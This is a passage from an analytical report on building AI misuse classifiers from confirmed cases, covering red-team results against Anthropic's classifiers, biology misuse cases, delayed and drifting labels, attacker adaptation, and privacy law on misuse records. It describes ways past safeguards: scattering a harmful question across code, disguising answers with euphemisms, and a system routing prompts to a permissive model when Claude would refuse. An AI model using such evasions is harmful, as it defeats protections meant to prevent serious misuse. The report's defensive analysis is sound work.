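This is good evidence that one example can be enough to block a method. But all six methods were in the training data, so the study doesn't show what happens when attackers invent a new one. The attacks also had distinctive forms, such as requests in Morse code, which are odd whoever sends them. ScopeCreep's question about a failing HTTPS request, however, is one an ordinary programmer might ask. Training a classifier on 1,000 imitations of it labelled "misuse" would teach the classifier to block ordinary programmers.

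#### What testers found next

Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 classifiers also train on generated examples, but these are generated from written rules instead of observed attacks. The 2025 system did well against held-out attacks, including strategies it had not seen. Human testers then found two kinds of attack that got past it. In one, they scattered the pieces of a harmful question across a computer program and had the model put them together. In the other, they had the model disguise its answer, for example by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings".

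More imitations of older attacks would probably not have closed these gaps, because the system classified prompts and answers separately. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a single classifier that evaluates the answer together with the prompt. They used their standard prompt classifier, with no special training for the new task.

In further tests, red-teamers found 13 serious weaknesses in the old design over 695,000 queries and two in the new one over 226,000. The rate per query fell by about half, but with so few weaknesses, two equally robust systems would produce a result at least this favourable to the new design about one time in four. The final version, which combined several improvements, had one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, and no tester found a jailbreak that worked on all eight test questions. Experts working outside the main testing programme found such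 jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

Imitation can therefore supply new wordings of a known method. It cannot be relied on to produce methods that nobody has found, since the generator is told to copy an example. Peng and colleagues distinguish imitation from automated red-teaming, in which a model searches for new attacks. That search may find methods before criminals do, but its results are test attacks, not confirmed misuse.

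Peng and colleagues also caution that learning from an observed attack works best when each failure does limited damage and the developer has time to respond. Waiting for the first example is a poor plan when one harmful answer could cause a disaster.

### Five cases in biology

Biological weapons are the clearest example of such a danger, and are also among those with the least data. In its September report, Anthropic describes five cases and says that, to its knowledge, no company had published evidence of this kind before.

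| Research | What Claude was used for | What the biology classifier did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | A grant application, and later editing | Blocked the requests about the grant |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Planning, data analysis and writing, over several weeks | Confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | A complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
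| Venom molecules, with painkillers among the stated goals | A catalogue and a system for designing new molecules | Mostly let the work through |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Computer design and progress reports | Mostly let the work through |

Anthropic banned accounts in these five cases, all of which involved getting around its regional restrictions. It does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it reports no resulting harm. The cases offer good labels for breach and for the model's contribution to the research, but they include no confirmed example of a biological weapon or an attempt to build one.

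Intent is especially hard to establish here because even the scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons, though most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If an investigator had asked one of those researchers about the purpose of an experiment, an honest answer would have been misleading.

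Five examples are also too few for a classifier to learn which details matter. If half of all scientific conversations share an irrelevant feature, such as a request for a table, the chance that all five cases have it is 1/2⁵, or one in 32. Among 1,000 independent features of this sort, about 31 would appear in all five cases by luck, and the classifier could learn to treat each one as a sign of misuse.

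The regional evasion is more misleading, because all five cases do share it. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial, and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A classifier that had learned to treat signs of such an institution as signs of a weapon would have been wrong about most of these efforts. Generating 1,000 imitations of each case would repeat these accidental features along with the relevant ones.

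People can learn more from a single case than a classifier can. After the chikungunya bans, the researchers' drafts described their changes to the virus as a loss of function rather than a gain. The toxin researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. An expert who reads about either trick can look for it in other conversations or write a rule about it.

Anthropic restricted its models without waiting for confirmed attacks. In the chikungunya case, its classifier blocked a request, which led to the investigation. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because its tests suggested that the model could significantly help a malicious user, and it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. In the terms used earlier, Anthropic acted on a high estimate of *b*, the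 harm a refusal might prevent, without knowing *p*, the share of users who are malicious.

In August 2026, after consulting experts, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. In the company's tests, the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. People asking about symptoms or lab results benefited most. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic plans to open those subjects to researchers after checking who they are.

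## Labels that arrive late, and attackers who change

A developer that waits for confirmed cases gets each label some time after the requests it describes. By then the attackers may have changed their methods, and the developer may have released a new model.

### From the request to the label

Labels arrive late because someone has to notice the activity, investigators have to finish the case, and engineers have to turn the finding into labels for particular requests.

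Published cases give dates for the first two. The operator of the 70 fake newsrooms registered their domains in mid-2025 and created most of the commenting accounts in June and July. The first sign of coordination Anthropic reports is from September 11. Its report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, so the ban came at least 11 weeks later. The public learned of the case in September 2026, more than a year after the operation began.

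Other cases took less time. The Russian freelancers started work on their drone swarm in mid-May 2026, and Anthropic had banned them by the end of August. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic blocked the request, investigated and banned the accounts, all within May. Anthropic has not published whether or when any of these requests became training labels.

Evidence of harm can take longer to appear than evidence of a breach. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account eight months before the shooting, and it kept its first rating of Stop News for a year.

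### "Not misuse" and "not yet confirmed"

An account that investigators have examined and cleared is probably benign, whereas one still under investigation is only unconfirmed.

Suppose 10,000 accounts become active on the same day, and investigators will eventually confirm misuse in 100 of them. Half of the confirmations arrive within the first 90 days, and half of those still outstanding arrive in each 90-day period after that.

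| Days since the activity | Confirmed so far | Still to be confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21 | 79 |
| 90 | 50 | 50 |
| 180 | 75 | 25 |
| 360 | 94 | 6 |

Engineers who label the accounts after 90 days would mistakenly mark 50 of them "benign", which is half of all the misuse that investigators will eventually find. They would have to wait 389 days to reduce that share to 5%.

Waiting helps only with misuse that someone will eventually find. If investigators catch 20% of misuse, 500 of these accounts involve misuse, and 400 of them will never be confirmed. The developer needs positive-unlabelled learning to account for those 400, and a model of the delay to account for confirmations that arrive late.

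### Estimating what is still to come

Advertisers developed such models because a person may see an advertisement and buy the product weeks later. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) reported delays of up to a month. Its method trains one model to predict whether a person will ever buy and another to predict how long the purchase will take. If more time than that has passed, the method treats the person as a non-buyer, and otherwise it is too early to tell.

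The same reasoning gives a probability for an unconfirmed account. Let *p* be the probability that investigators will eventually confirm an account of this kind, and *S*(*t*) the share of confirmations that take longer than *t* days. If *t* days have passed without a confirmation, the probability that one is still to come is

*pS*(*t*) / (1 − *p* + *pS*(*t*)).

With *p* = 20% and the delays in the table, the probability is 11% after 90 days and 1.5% after 360. Engineers could use these figures as graded labels instead of marking the account "benign" on an arbitrary date.

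An accurate answer requires an accurate *S*(*t*). Chapelle's model assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution, which is the steady halving in the example. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, point out that real delays often don't follow this distribution, so they estimate the shape of the curve from the data. Misuse would probably need this flexibility, since investigators may confirm hundreds of accounts on the day they close a case. A developer with one year of records also can't measure how many confirmations take longer than a year.

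*Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes a way to train a model without waiting for outcomes. Engineers label each new case negative immediately and add a second copy labelled positive if the outcome arrives later. Suppose investigators will eventually confirm misuse in 90 of 100 similar accounts. The training data then contain 100 "benign" labels and 90 "misuse" labels, so the model's score settles at 90/190, or 47%, which is far too low. Engineers can recover the true probability of 90% by converting the score to odds (90/100), provided that all the confirmations have arrived.

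### How payment companies cope with late labels

In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) measured how long investigators took to block compromised cards in a working fraud system. Investigators blocked only 1% of the cards within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. They blocked most of the rest within a week to ten days, though cardholders sometimes took weeks to report frauds that the system had missed.

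Online shops also learn of fraud from chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a payment that the cardholder disputes. According to *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018), chargebacks often arrive late, while decisions by human reviewers arrive within minutes or hours but are less reliable. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) combines two classifiers, one trained on delayed labels and the other on investigators' recent feedback. An AI developer could likewise combine a classifier trained on closed cases with one trained on investigators' provisional judgements.

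Nguyen and colleagues also found that payments made while a transaction awaits review can help show whether it was fraudulent. More than 90% of compromised cards had another transaction within a day of the first fraud, often before anyone had reviewed it. A first payment abroad may look suspicious, but several more in the same place suggest that the cardholder is travelling. A model given both earlier and later payments outperformed one given only earlier payments. Later requests could also help explain a suspicious conversation with an AI model, if the user keeps the same account.

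AI developers have no regular equivalent of the chargeback. Cardholders can see a false charge on their statements and want their money back. A victim of the dating-app scam might complain to a bank but would not know which company's model wrote the messages. A year without a complaint is therefore much weaker evidence that an account is benign than that a card payment was legitimate.

### Labels that take time to settle

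Labels can also change after they arrive. Malware researchers often get theirs from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus programs. *Maat* (2020) compared the results for one collection of Android apps over two weeks in April 2019 and found that only 15% of the apps had exactly the same verdicts at the end. The overall label may have changed for far fewer than the other 85%, since a changed verdict from one program is enough to break an exact match. *Benchmarking Label Dynamics of VirusTotal Engines* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) recorded daily labels for more than 14,000 files over a year because researchers were using the service without knowing when its labels had become stable.

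Training a classifier on labels that were not yet available can make it look better than it is. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, retrained a malware detector every week on files that people had submitted over two and a half years. Using only the labels available on each training date, it caught 72% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.5%. With labels collected months later, it caught 91%. No real detector could have achieved the second figure, because the later labels did not exist when it would have been trained. A developer that tests a misuse classifier on last year's traffic should likewise train it only on confirmations that investigators had made before that traffic arrived.

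Expert review can replace much of the wait for labels. When Miller and colleagues simulated 80 accurate expert reviews a day, malware detection rose from 72% to 89%. Ten reviews a day raised it to 77%. The simulated experts took their answers from scans made at least eight months later, so real investigators would have to be as accurate on the first day to match these results. When the simulated experts caught 90% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless files, detection was still 82%.

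### Correct labels that go out of date

A correct, settled label can still be a poor guide to next year's traffic because of "concept drift", a change in incoming data that makes a trained model obsolete.

Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured its effect on two well-known Android malware classifiers, DREBIN and MaMaDroid. They used 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. They stopped at 2016 partly because antivirus labels take about a year to stabilise. The scores below are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high.

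| How the researchers chose training and test apps | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all three years | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the last row reflects real use, where new families of malware appear after training. A random split usually puts related programs in both the training and the test data, as it does with conversations from one operation. The random split also gave the classifiers more apps to learn from, so drift may not explain the whole gap between the first and last rows.

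The second row shows a problem that can also arise when training on confirmed misuse. When the malware is older than the harmless apps, a classifier can succeed by learning to tell old apps from new ones, for example by the Android functions they use. Confirmed misuse is nearly always older than the latest traffic. If engineers train a classifier on last year's misuse cases and last week's ordinary conversations, it could learn to treat any mention of a recent software release as a sign that a conversation is harmless. They can avoid this by taking both kinds of example from the same months.

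Language-model safeguards also become less accurate over time. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) found in *JailbreaksOverTime* that a detector trained on one month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The extended version of the malware study, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

Labels can go out of date even if attackers do nothing new. Suppose 100 attackers and 900 honest users send a certain request one year, so 10% of the senders are malicious. The next year the same 100 attackers send it, but so do 9,900 honest users. Only 1% of the senders are now malicious, so a classifier trained on the first year's labels would overstate the risk tenfold.

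### Labels from weaker models

Newer AI models also change what people can do by misusing them. Apart from one distillation case, the misuse in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved only Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, so training data built from the report would mostly describe misuse of models less capable than Anthropic's best.

Each label should record which model answered, because a "minor contribution" from one model could be a badly wrong label for the same request to a stronger model. In the virology cases, the bird-flu researcher worked with Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, and Anthropic judged that they gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. Opus 5 supplied much more of the orthopoxvirus grant application, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design, the dosing and the statistical plans. The two projects differed, so the cases are not a clean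 comparison of the models. A finding about the user's intent is much more likely to remain accurate when the model changes.

Safeguards also affect which models appear in the record. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities by training on its answers. It gave up after Anthropic's safeguards degraded the attempt, then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose these models specifically because they thought the safeguards were weaker. The many confirmed cases on older models may therefore partly show where attackers went after stronger safeguards stopped them. They are poor evidence of what attackers would do with Fable if they got around its safeguards.

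### How attackers adapt

Some attackers change only the style of their text. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes scammers, probably in Cambodia, who told ChatGPT to remove em-dashes from its answers, apparently because people saw them as a sign of AI writing. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic had Claude remove its usual formatting from radio news. A classifier could learn to detect such instructions, but many honest users also want their emails to sound less like AI writing.

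Other attackers test the safeguards systematically. One AI company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. The operator of the covert service for virologists built a system that sent prompts to a more permissive model if Claude would refuse them. The system included an automated test that failed if such a prompt reached Claude. As the system improved, Anthropic would see fewer dangerous requests from these users, although the research would continue elsewhere. A classifier retrained on Anthropic's recent traffic would then learn to associate such users mostly with harmless editing requests.

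GTG-20006 attacked Ukrainian and European government bodies, among others, and Anthropic's evidence about the group fits public reports linking it to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. It used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. When a product had, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected again, and then prepared it for use. In the past, when defenders published a new detection rule, attackers had to rewrite their malware by hand. Anthropic warns that, at least in theory, capable attackers can now get around such rules faster than defenders can write them.

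### Whether goals outlast wording

One reply is that these changes are superficial. Scammers may stop using em-dashes, but they still contact strangers, excite or frighten them, and take their money. OpenAI found that most of the scam activity it disrupted added AI to existing methods. Anthropic found that none of the hacking operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique. GTG-20006 changed its malware with every rebuild but kept giving its agents the same task.

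If this is right, developers should label what an attacker was trying to do and in what steps, instead of teaching a classifier the exact words or code. They could then also afford to wait longer for accurate labels. Suppose again that half of the outstanding confirmations arrive every 90 days, and that half of the patterns in the labels fall out of use every *h* days. After *t* days, the share of eventual labels that have arrived and still describe current misuse is

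(1 − 2^(−*t*/90)) × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

If the labels describe wording and *h* is 180 days, this share peaks at 38% after 143 days. If they describe workflows and *h* is five years, it peaks at 82% after about 13 months. Both values of *h* are guesses, but the comparison shows why labels for lasting patterns are more useful, even when they arrive late.

Five years is probably too long an estimate for workflows. Anthropic reported GTG-1002's largely autonomous attacks in November 2025. By September 2026, it had found the same way of working in every class of hacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. A classifier trained to recognise a person asking for one piece of malicious code at a time could miss an agent that runs a whole break-in from a single instruction.

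Attackers' goals change more slowly than their workflows, but are harder to infer from a conversation. Authorised security testers, for example, may alter a program until antivirus software stops flagging it, as GTG-20006's agents did. The label "evading detection" would stay current for years, but anyone applying it would still need evidence about who was asking.

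## Privacy limits on keeping and training on misuse records

Evidence about who made a request is usually personal data, and privacy rules limit how long a developer may keep it and what the developer may train on it. The records often include other people's data as well as the suspect's. The Chinese app studio's conversations must contain much of what real users wrote to its fake dating profiles. The hacktivist GTG-50029 took records listing people's political opinions, and any that passed through Claude are now in Anthropic's logs. Where an attacker used a stolen key, the same log also contains the key owner's ordinary work.

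Published reports leave out nearly all of the underlying records, which protects victims but makes the reports unsuitable as training data. A report labels a whole operation as misuse, describes its methods and perhaps quotes a few prompts, but it contains no set of labelled requests and no benign traffic for comparison. Outside researchers can write imitation requests from the description, but a classifier trained on them would learn the researchers' guesses about what the real requests looked like.

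Releasing the conversations from misuse cases would expose the victims a second time and show other attackers what had worked. Opening the logs of just one user, the Tumbler Ridge shooter, took a lawsuit and a judge's order even though the shooter was dead, and the logs were still redacted.

### How long the conversations last

Developers usually keep flagged conversations longer than ordinary ones. Anthropic lists its retention periods for consumers in *How long do you store my data?* and for businesses in *How long do you store my organization's data?* For both groups, Anthropic may also keep a safety classifier's scores for up to seven years. OpenAI's policy sets no fixed period for flagged ChatGPT prompts, according to a reply to Sunny12 in the OpenAI forum thread *Data retention policy in chatgpt*. Google's *Abuse monitoring* covers the Gemini API, which lets other companies' programs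 use Gemini.

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude apps for consumers | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | Up to 2 years |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years |
| ChatGPT for consumers | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | No fixed period |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer where reasonably necessary to prevent harm |
| Gemini API | 55 days | No separate period |
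| Most Gemini models on Google Cloud | No prompt logging for abuse checks | Up to 90 days |

These periods are short compared with the length of an investigation. In the earlier example of delayed labels, only 21% of confirmations had arrived by day 30 and 35% by day 55. Anthropic banned the operator of the 70 fake newsrooms at least 11 weeks after the first sign of coordination.

Because of retention rules, an investigator who follows up an outside tip on day 60 may find only the API conversations that a classifier had already flagged. The requests that looked innocent are the most likely to have been deleted, even though an investigation would add the most information about them. This strengthens the feedback loop in which monitors are trained mostly on what they already detect.

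### What the companies may train on

Consumers can usually refuse to have their conversations used for training, but Anthropic makes an exception for flagged ones. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, recorded this exception and the company's switch from opt-in to opt-out consent in September 2025. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, the company may still use flagged conversations to improve its internal safety models and advance its safety research. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* lists training models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its rules, as one of the permitted uses.

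These pages describe misuse classifiers, but Anthropic's separate notice about how it trains its language models is broader. It lists flagged conversations as a source of training data and lets the company use personal data from them at every stage of training, including when it teaches the model to avoid harmful answers. Read literally, the notice permits Anthropic to train model behaviour on confirmed misuse cases, but it does not establish that Anthropic does so.

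OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* allows training on consumer conversations unless the user opts out, and mentions no exception for flagged conversations. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default. Anthropic likewise promises in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* never to train on business data without explicit permission.

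Google's rules on training models with abuse logs depend on the product. The only models it may train on logs from the Gemini API are those that enforce its policies, and it rules out training any model on logs from Google Cloud. The consumer app's terms are looser. Google lists protecting users and the public among its uses of the data, and extends those uses to its generative models.

These differences help clarify what Google may have meant when it said it used misuse findings to strengthen Gemini itself. If the present API terms applied at the time, Google could not have trained Gemini on the attackers' API logs. Engineers could still have used conversations from the consumer app. They could also have written new examples after learning how the attacks worked, which the terms cover in much less detail than training on the logs.

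### Customers who disappear from the labels

Under a zero-data-retention contract, a developer agrees not to store a customer's prompts or the model's answers after processing the request. Banks, hospitals and law firms want such contracts because they have duties of confidentiality.

Even under zero retention, Anthropic's *API and data retention* lets the company keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child abuse material. OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers to investigate severe risks, after notifying those customers in writing. On Google Cloud, customers with a master agreement are exempt from abuse logging by default for most Gemini models.

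OpenAI customers who store API data in Australia, Canada, Japan, India, Singapore, South Korea or the United Kingdom must have zero retention or a similar control that keeps their text out of the abuse logs. Misuse labels drawn from those logs will therefore underrepresent these customers and, probably, their languages.

Privacy limits remove benign examples from the training data as well as misuse. Suppose 100 attackers and 1,000 legitimate users send the same security question from ordinary accounts, while 9,000 employees of banks and hospitals send it under zero retention, so their requests aren't stored. Attackers would make up 100/1,100, or 9%, of the senders in the training data. If none of the employees is malicious, the true share is 100/10,100, or 1%. A classifier trained on this data would greatly overestimate the question's risk.

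Weighting cases by how likely they were to be detected cannot fix this, because the developer keeps no text from these customers to weight. The lack of stored text also makes these customers' keys attractive to thieves.

#### Monitoring without reading

In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring conversations with its Fable and Mythos models to be kept for at least 30 days. Anthropic argues in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works. Staff cannot read the stored conversations by default, and Anthropic records every access in a log that reviewers cannot alter.

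In August, OpenAI previewed a zero-retention alternative to Anthropic's data log requirement (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated monitors that examine related conversations together in storage the customer controls. OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer chooses to share more.

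Anthropic then announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, to be released in phases starting that autumn. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for a limited time until they move to the new system. The system sends alerts to the customer, whose own staff can investigate.

These systems may preserve much of the protection of monitoring, but they are of little use for training because the developer receives a category without the conversation it describes. The customer's staff may confirm the case, but a customer such as a bank has little reason to send its AI supplier the details of an employee's fraud. A developer could instead train the classifier inside the customer's storage and collect only the changes to its weights, but neither company describes doing this.

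### European data-protection law

A developer must follow the law regardless of what its terms allow. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable living people, including victims and bystanders who never accepted the developer's terms. Several of its rules apply to misuse records.

Purpose limitation requires a company to collect data for specified purposes and not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. A user supplies a conversation to get an answer. Checking the conversation for abuse is a related purpose stated in the terms, and training a misuse classifier is arguably part of the same work. Training a general model on the conversation is harder to connect to the original purpose.

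The company also needs a legal basis. Fortune (2024) reports that the big AI companies have generally relied on "legitimate interest", the vaguest one available. It applies only if the interest is lawful, the processing is necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. An archived version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists detecting misuse as such an interest. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, supported this kind of claim in Opinion 28/2024, where it gave building AI to detect fraudulent behaviour as an example. The developer still has to show that the processing is necessary, which is difficult if artificial examples would work as well.

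A legitimate interest is not enough for "special categories" of data, which include political opinions, health, religion and sexual orientation. Processing them requires a further exception, such as explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest. This often makes the most harmful cases the hardest to use lawfully. For example, the people in GTG-50029's stolen files have not consented to any use of their data, and messages on a dating app often reveal sexual orientation.

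People can ask a company to erase their data, though the company may refuse on certain grounds. A conversation is simple to erase from a database, but erasing it from a trained model may require retraining. Anthropic tells users that deleted chats remain in models it has already trained. The Board concluded in its opinion that a model trained on personal data may itself count as personal data if people could extract that data from it.

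The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. Anthropic states that it makes no such decisions. It bans about 63,000 accounts a day, so this is plausible only if people review the bans that have such effects, or if losing an account rarely has them. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A misuse score could also be one if other companies used it to turn people away.

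#### Is "confirmed malicious" criminal-offence data?

Article 10 of the GDPR allows a company to process data about criminal convictions and offences only under the control of an official authority or where EU or national law authorises it with safeguards. If a developer's labels fall under this article, the developer needs more than a legitimate interest to process them lawfully.

There is a good argument that many confirmed misuse records count as criminal-offence data, because a label such as "confirmed fraud" or "confirmed hacking" alleges a crime when attached to an identifiable person. In *GC and Others* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice applied the EU rules on such data to information about criminal proceedings, whether or not the proceedings had established an offence. British law expressly includes the "alleged commission" of offences, and the UK regulator's guidance includes unproven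 allegations.

Developers can reply that their labels record breaches of contract, not crimes. Banning someone for using Claude from an unsupported country does not accuse them of a crime, and much of the propaganda in the published cases may be legal. The European judgment concerned official proceedings, not the conclusions of a private company's investigator. The people behind some operations also remain anonymous, though an email or IP address can be enough to make a person identifiable.

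Whether Article 10 of the GDPR applies to a misuse label probably depends on what the label records. "Breach: covert political accounts" is much less likely to fall under it than "this person ran an investment scam". A training example with no link to anyone is safer still. No regulator appears to have published guidance on AI developers' misuse labels, so a developer holding accusations against named people would be wise to assume that Article 10 applies and look for a national law that authorises holding them. The UK's Data Protection Act, for example, allows some processing to prevent fraud and other unlawful acts.

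### Rare examples and memorisation

Removing the account name from a conversation does not fully protect privacy, because a model can memorise the text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, including people's names and contact details. Some of the passages appeared in only one training document.

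Models are more likely to memorise repeated examples, and engineers often repeat rare examples to balance a training set. A model may also memorise the details of unusual examples because they are harder to learn from general patterns.

The privacy risk depends on what the model outputs. A general model trained on a victim's message might reproduce it for any user. A classifier that outputs only a score cannot reproduce the message, but an outsider may be able to work out from its scores whether a particular conversation was in the training data.

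#### A limit on each example's influence

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single example has much influence on the result. Let *D* and *D*′ be two training sets that differ in one example, *M* the randomised training procedure, and *S* any set of possible trained models. The procedure is ε-differentially private if

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε · P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*).

At ε = 0.1, including an example can make any outcome at most about 1.11 times as likely. Practical methods usually also allow a tiny probability, δ, of exceeding this limit.

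For a group of *k* examples, the differential privacy guarantee replaces ε with *k*ε, so a small ε limits how much a model can learn from a rare group. Suppose that, without five biology cases, training has a 10% chance of producing a classifier that recognises their method. With the five cases included and ε = 0.1, the chance is at most 10% × *e*^0.5, or 16.5%. For 500 cases the factor is *e*^50, which is too large to limit the chance in practice. Developers can choose a larger ε, but at ε = 2 the factor for five cases is about 22,000, so the formal protection for the group is very weak.

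The usual privacy-preserving training method limits how much each example can change the model in one step, a procedure called clipping, and then adds random noise. Suppose a batch contains 998 benign conversations and two misuse cases, each example's effect is clipped to 1, and the noise has a typical size of 5. The benign examples can have a combined effect of up to 998 if they all change the model in the same direction, while the two misuse cases can have a combined effect of at most 2, which the noise easily hides. Clipping also tends to reduce the effect of rare examples most, because the model gets them wrong more often and they would otherwise change it more.

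Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) demonstrated the effect in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*. In one experiment with handwritten digits, they cut the number of eights from almost 6,000 to 500, so a batch of 256 images contained only two or three. Private training lowered accuracy on the eights much more than on the common digits. In another experiment, a privately trained model that classified faces by gender lost more accuracy on darker-skinned faces, which were scarce in its training data.

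Later work has made private training practical for language models. Google trained VaultGemma (2025), a one-billion-parameter model, from the start with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (roughly, word fragments). Google found no detectable memorisation, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary ones from five years earlier. The guarantee covers only a single sequence, so a scam victim whose messages fill 50 sequences gets far less protection. Protecting everything one person wrote would need more noise.

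### Using a case without exposing people

#### Aggregate analysis

Anthropic's tool Clio groups conversations by topic and avoids showing analysts the raw text (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A model summarises each conversation, the system groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group while leaving out private details. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, where the pattern across conversations was more revealing than the individual conversations.

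The minimum group size protects individuals but also hides the rarest misuse. Safety staff can trace a suspicious group back to its accounts under strict access controls, but doing so involves personal data again. *Urania* (2025), from researchers at Google, adds a differential-privacy guarantee to a similar kind of analysis, and that guarantee also favours common patterns. Developers can use aggregate summaries to learn where to look and how a kind of misuse works, but not as a source of labelled requests.

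#### Redaction and rewriting

Engineers can delete names, addresses and passwords before training. This can also help the classifier by removing accidental clues, such as the Donetsk coordinate in the drone case. But the target's identity may be the only thing that distinguishes an attack on a hospital from an exercise. Deleting names also doesn't always protect privacy, since a detailed description of a dissident can be enough to identify that person.

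Cutting links between conversations causes a similar loss. Under its March 2025 terms, Google kept human-reviewed Gemini conversations for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Removing the account link protects the user, but engineers can no longer tell which requests belonged to the same operation.

Engineers can protect privacy further by training on generated imitations of a real case, like those Peng and colleagues made of jailbreaks, with invented people in place of the real ones. This is probably the best option for misuse with a distinctive method. Someone must still check that no real details remain, and data-protection law still applies to generating the imitations because that step processes the original record.

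#### Sharing indicators

Companies can share clues about misuse without sharing users' conversations. In Lantern, the Tech Coalition's online child-safety programme launched in 2023, companies share signals such as email addresses, usernames and file hashes. The Coalition says that a signal is a lead for the recipient to investigate, not proof of abuse. AI developers could share the addresses of scam websites, malware hashes and phone numbers in the same way.

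An email address is still personal data, and hashing it offers little protection because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for matches. Indicators also go out of date quickly when attackers open new accounts. They help a company find its own cases, which it could use to make labels, but the indicators themselves would be poor training data.

### Protecting victims and protecting suspects

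The main argument for using these records more widely is that victims also have privacy, and other interests, to protect. The dating-app users had shared intimate messages with an operation that deceived them. If its records could help stop a similar operation, deleting them would protect the victims' old messages but leave other people exposed. Attackers also often divide their work between several companies' models, so one developer's records may contain information that another lacks.

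The scale of the monitoring is the first argument for restraint. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* describes companies trying to prevent abuse while reassuring users about privacy. It also reports that OpenAI's reviewers can refer some users to the police. Users tell chatbots about illnesses, crimes and family disputes. If every conversation might become evidence, some users will stop asking for help, including people who would have been talked out of doing harm. Governments may also demand records that a company collected for safety.

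Mistaken labels are the other danger. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in half a year. A company can correct its own mistake, but if it had shared the label with five others, each would need to receive and apply the correction. Retention periods can also make mistakes harder to correct. A company may keep a classifier score for seven years but the flagged conversation for only two, so for the last five years nobody could check the score against the conversation.

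A reasonable compromise would set separate limits for each use. Investigators need linked, identifiable records while a case is open. Once it closes, a misuse classifier can often be trained on redacted or rewritten examples, and the original conversations should be used only where those examples have been shown not to work. The case for training general models on the originals is weakest, because these models reach the most users and can repeat what they memorise. Every label should expire no later than the evidence for it, and a successful appeal should remove the label from shared lists and future training sets.

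## Training a filter and training the model's own judgement

Privacy is one reason to train misuse classifiers on confirmed cases but keep the original conversations out of the training data for general models. Classifiers and general models also receive different information, and a developer can correct a mistake in a classifier far more easily than one in a general model.

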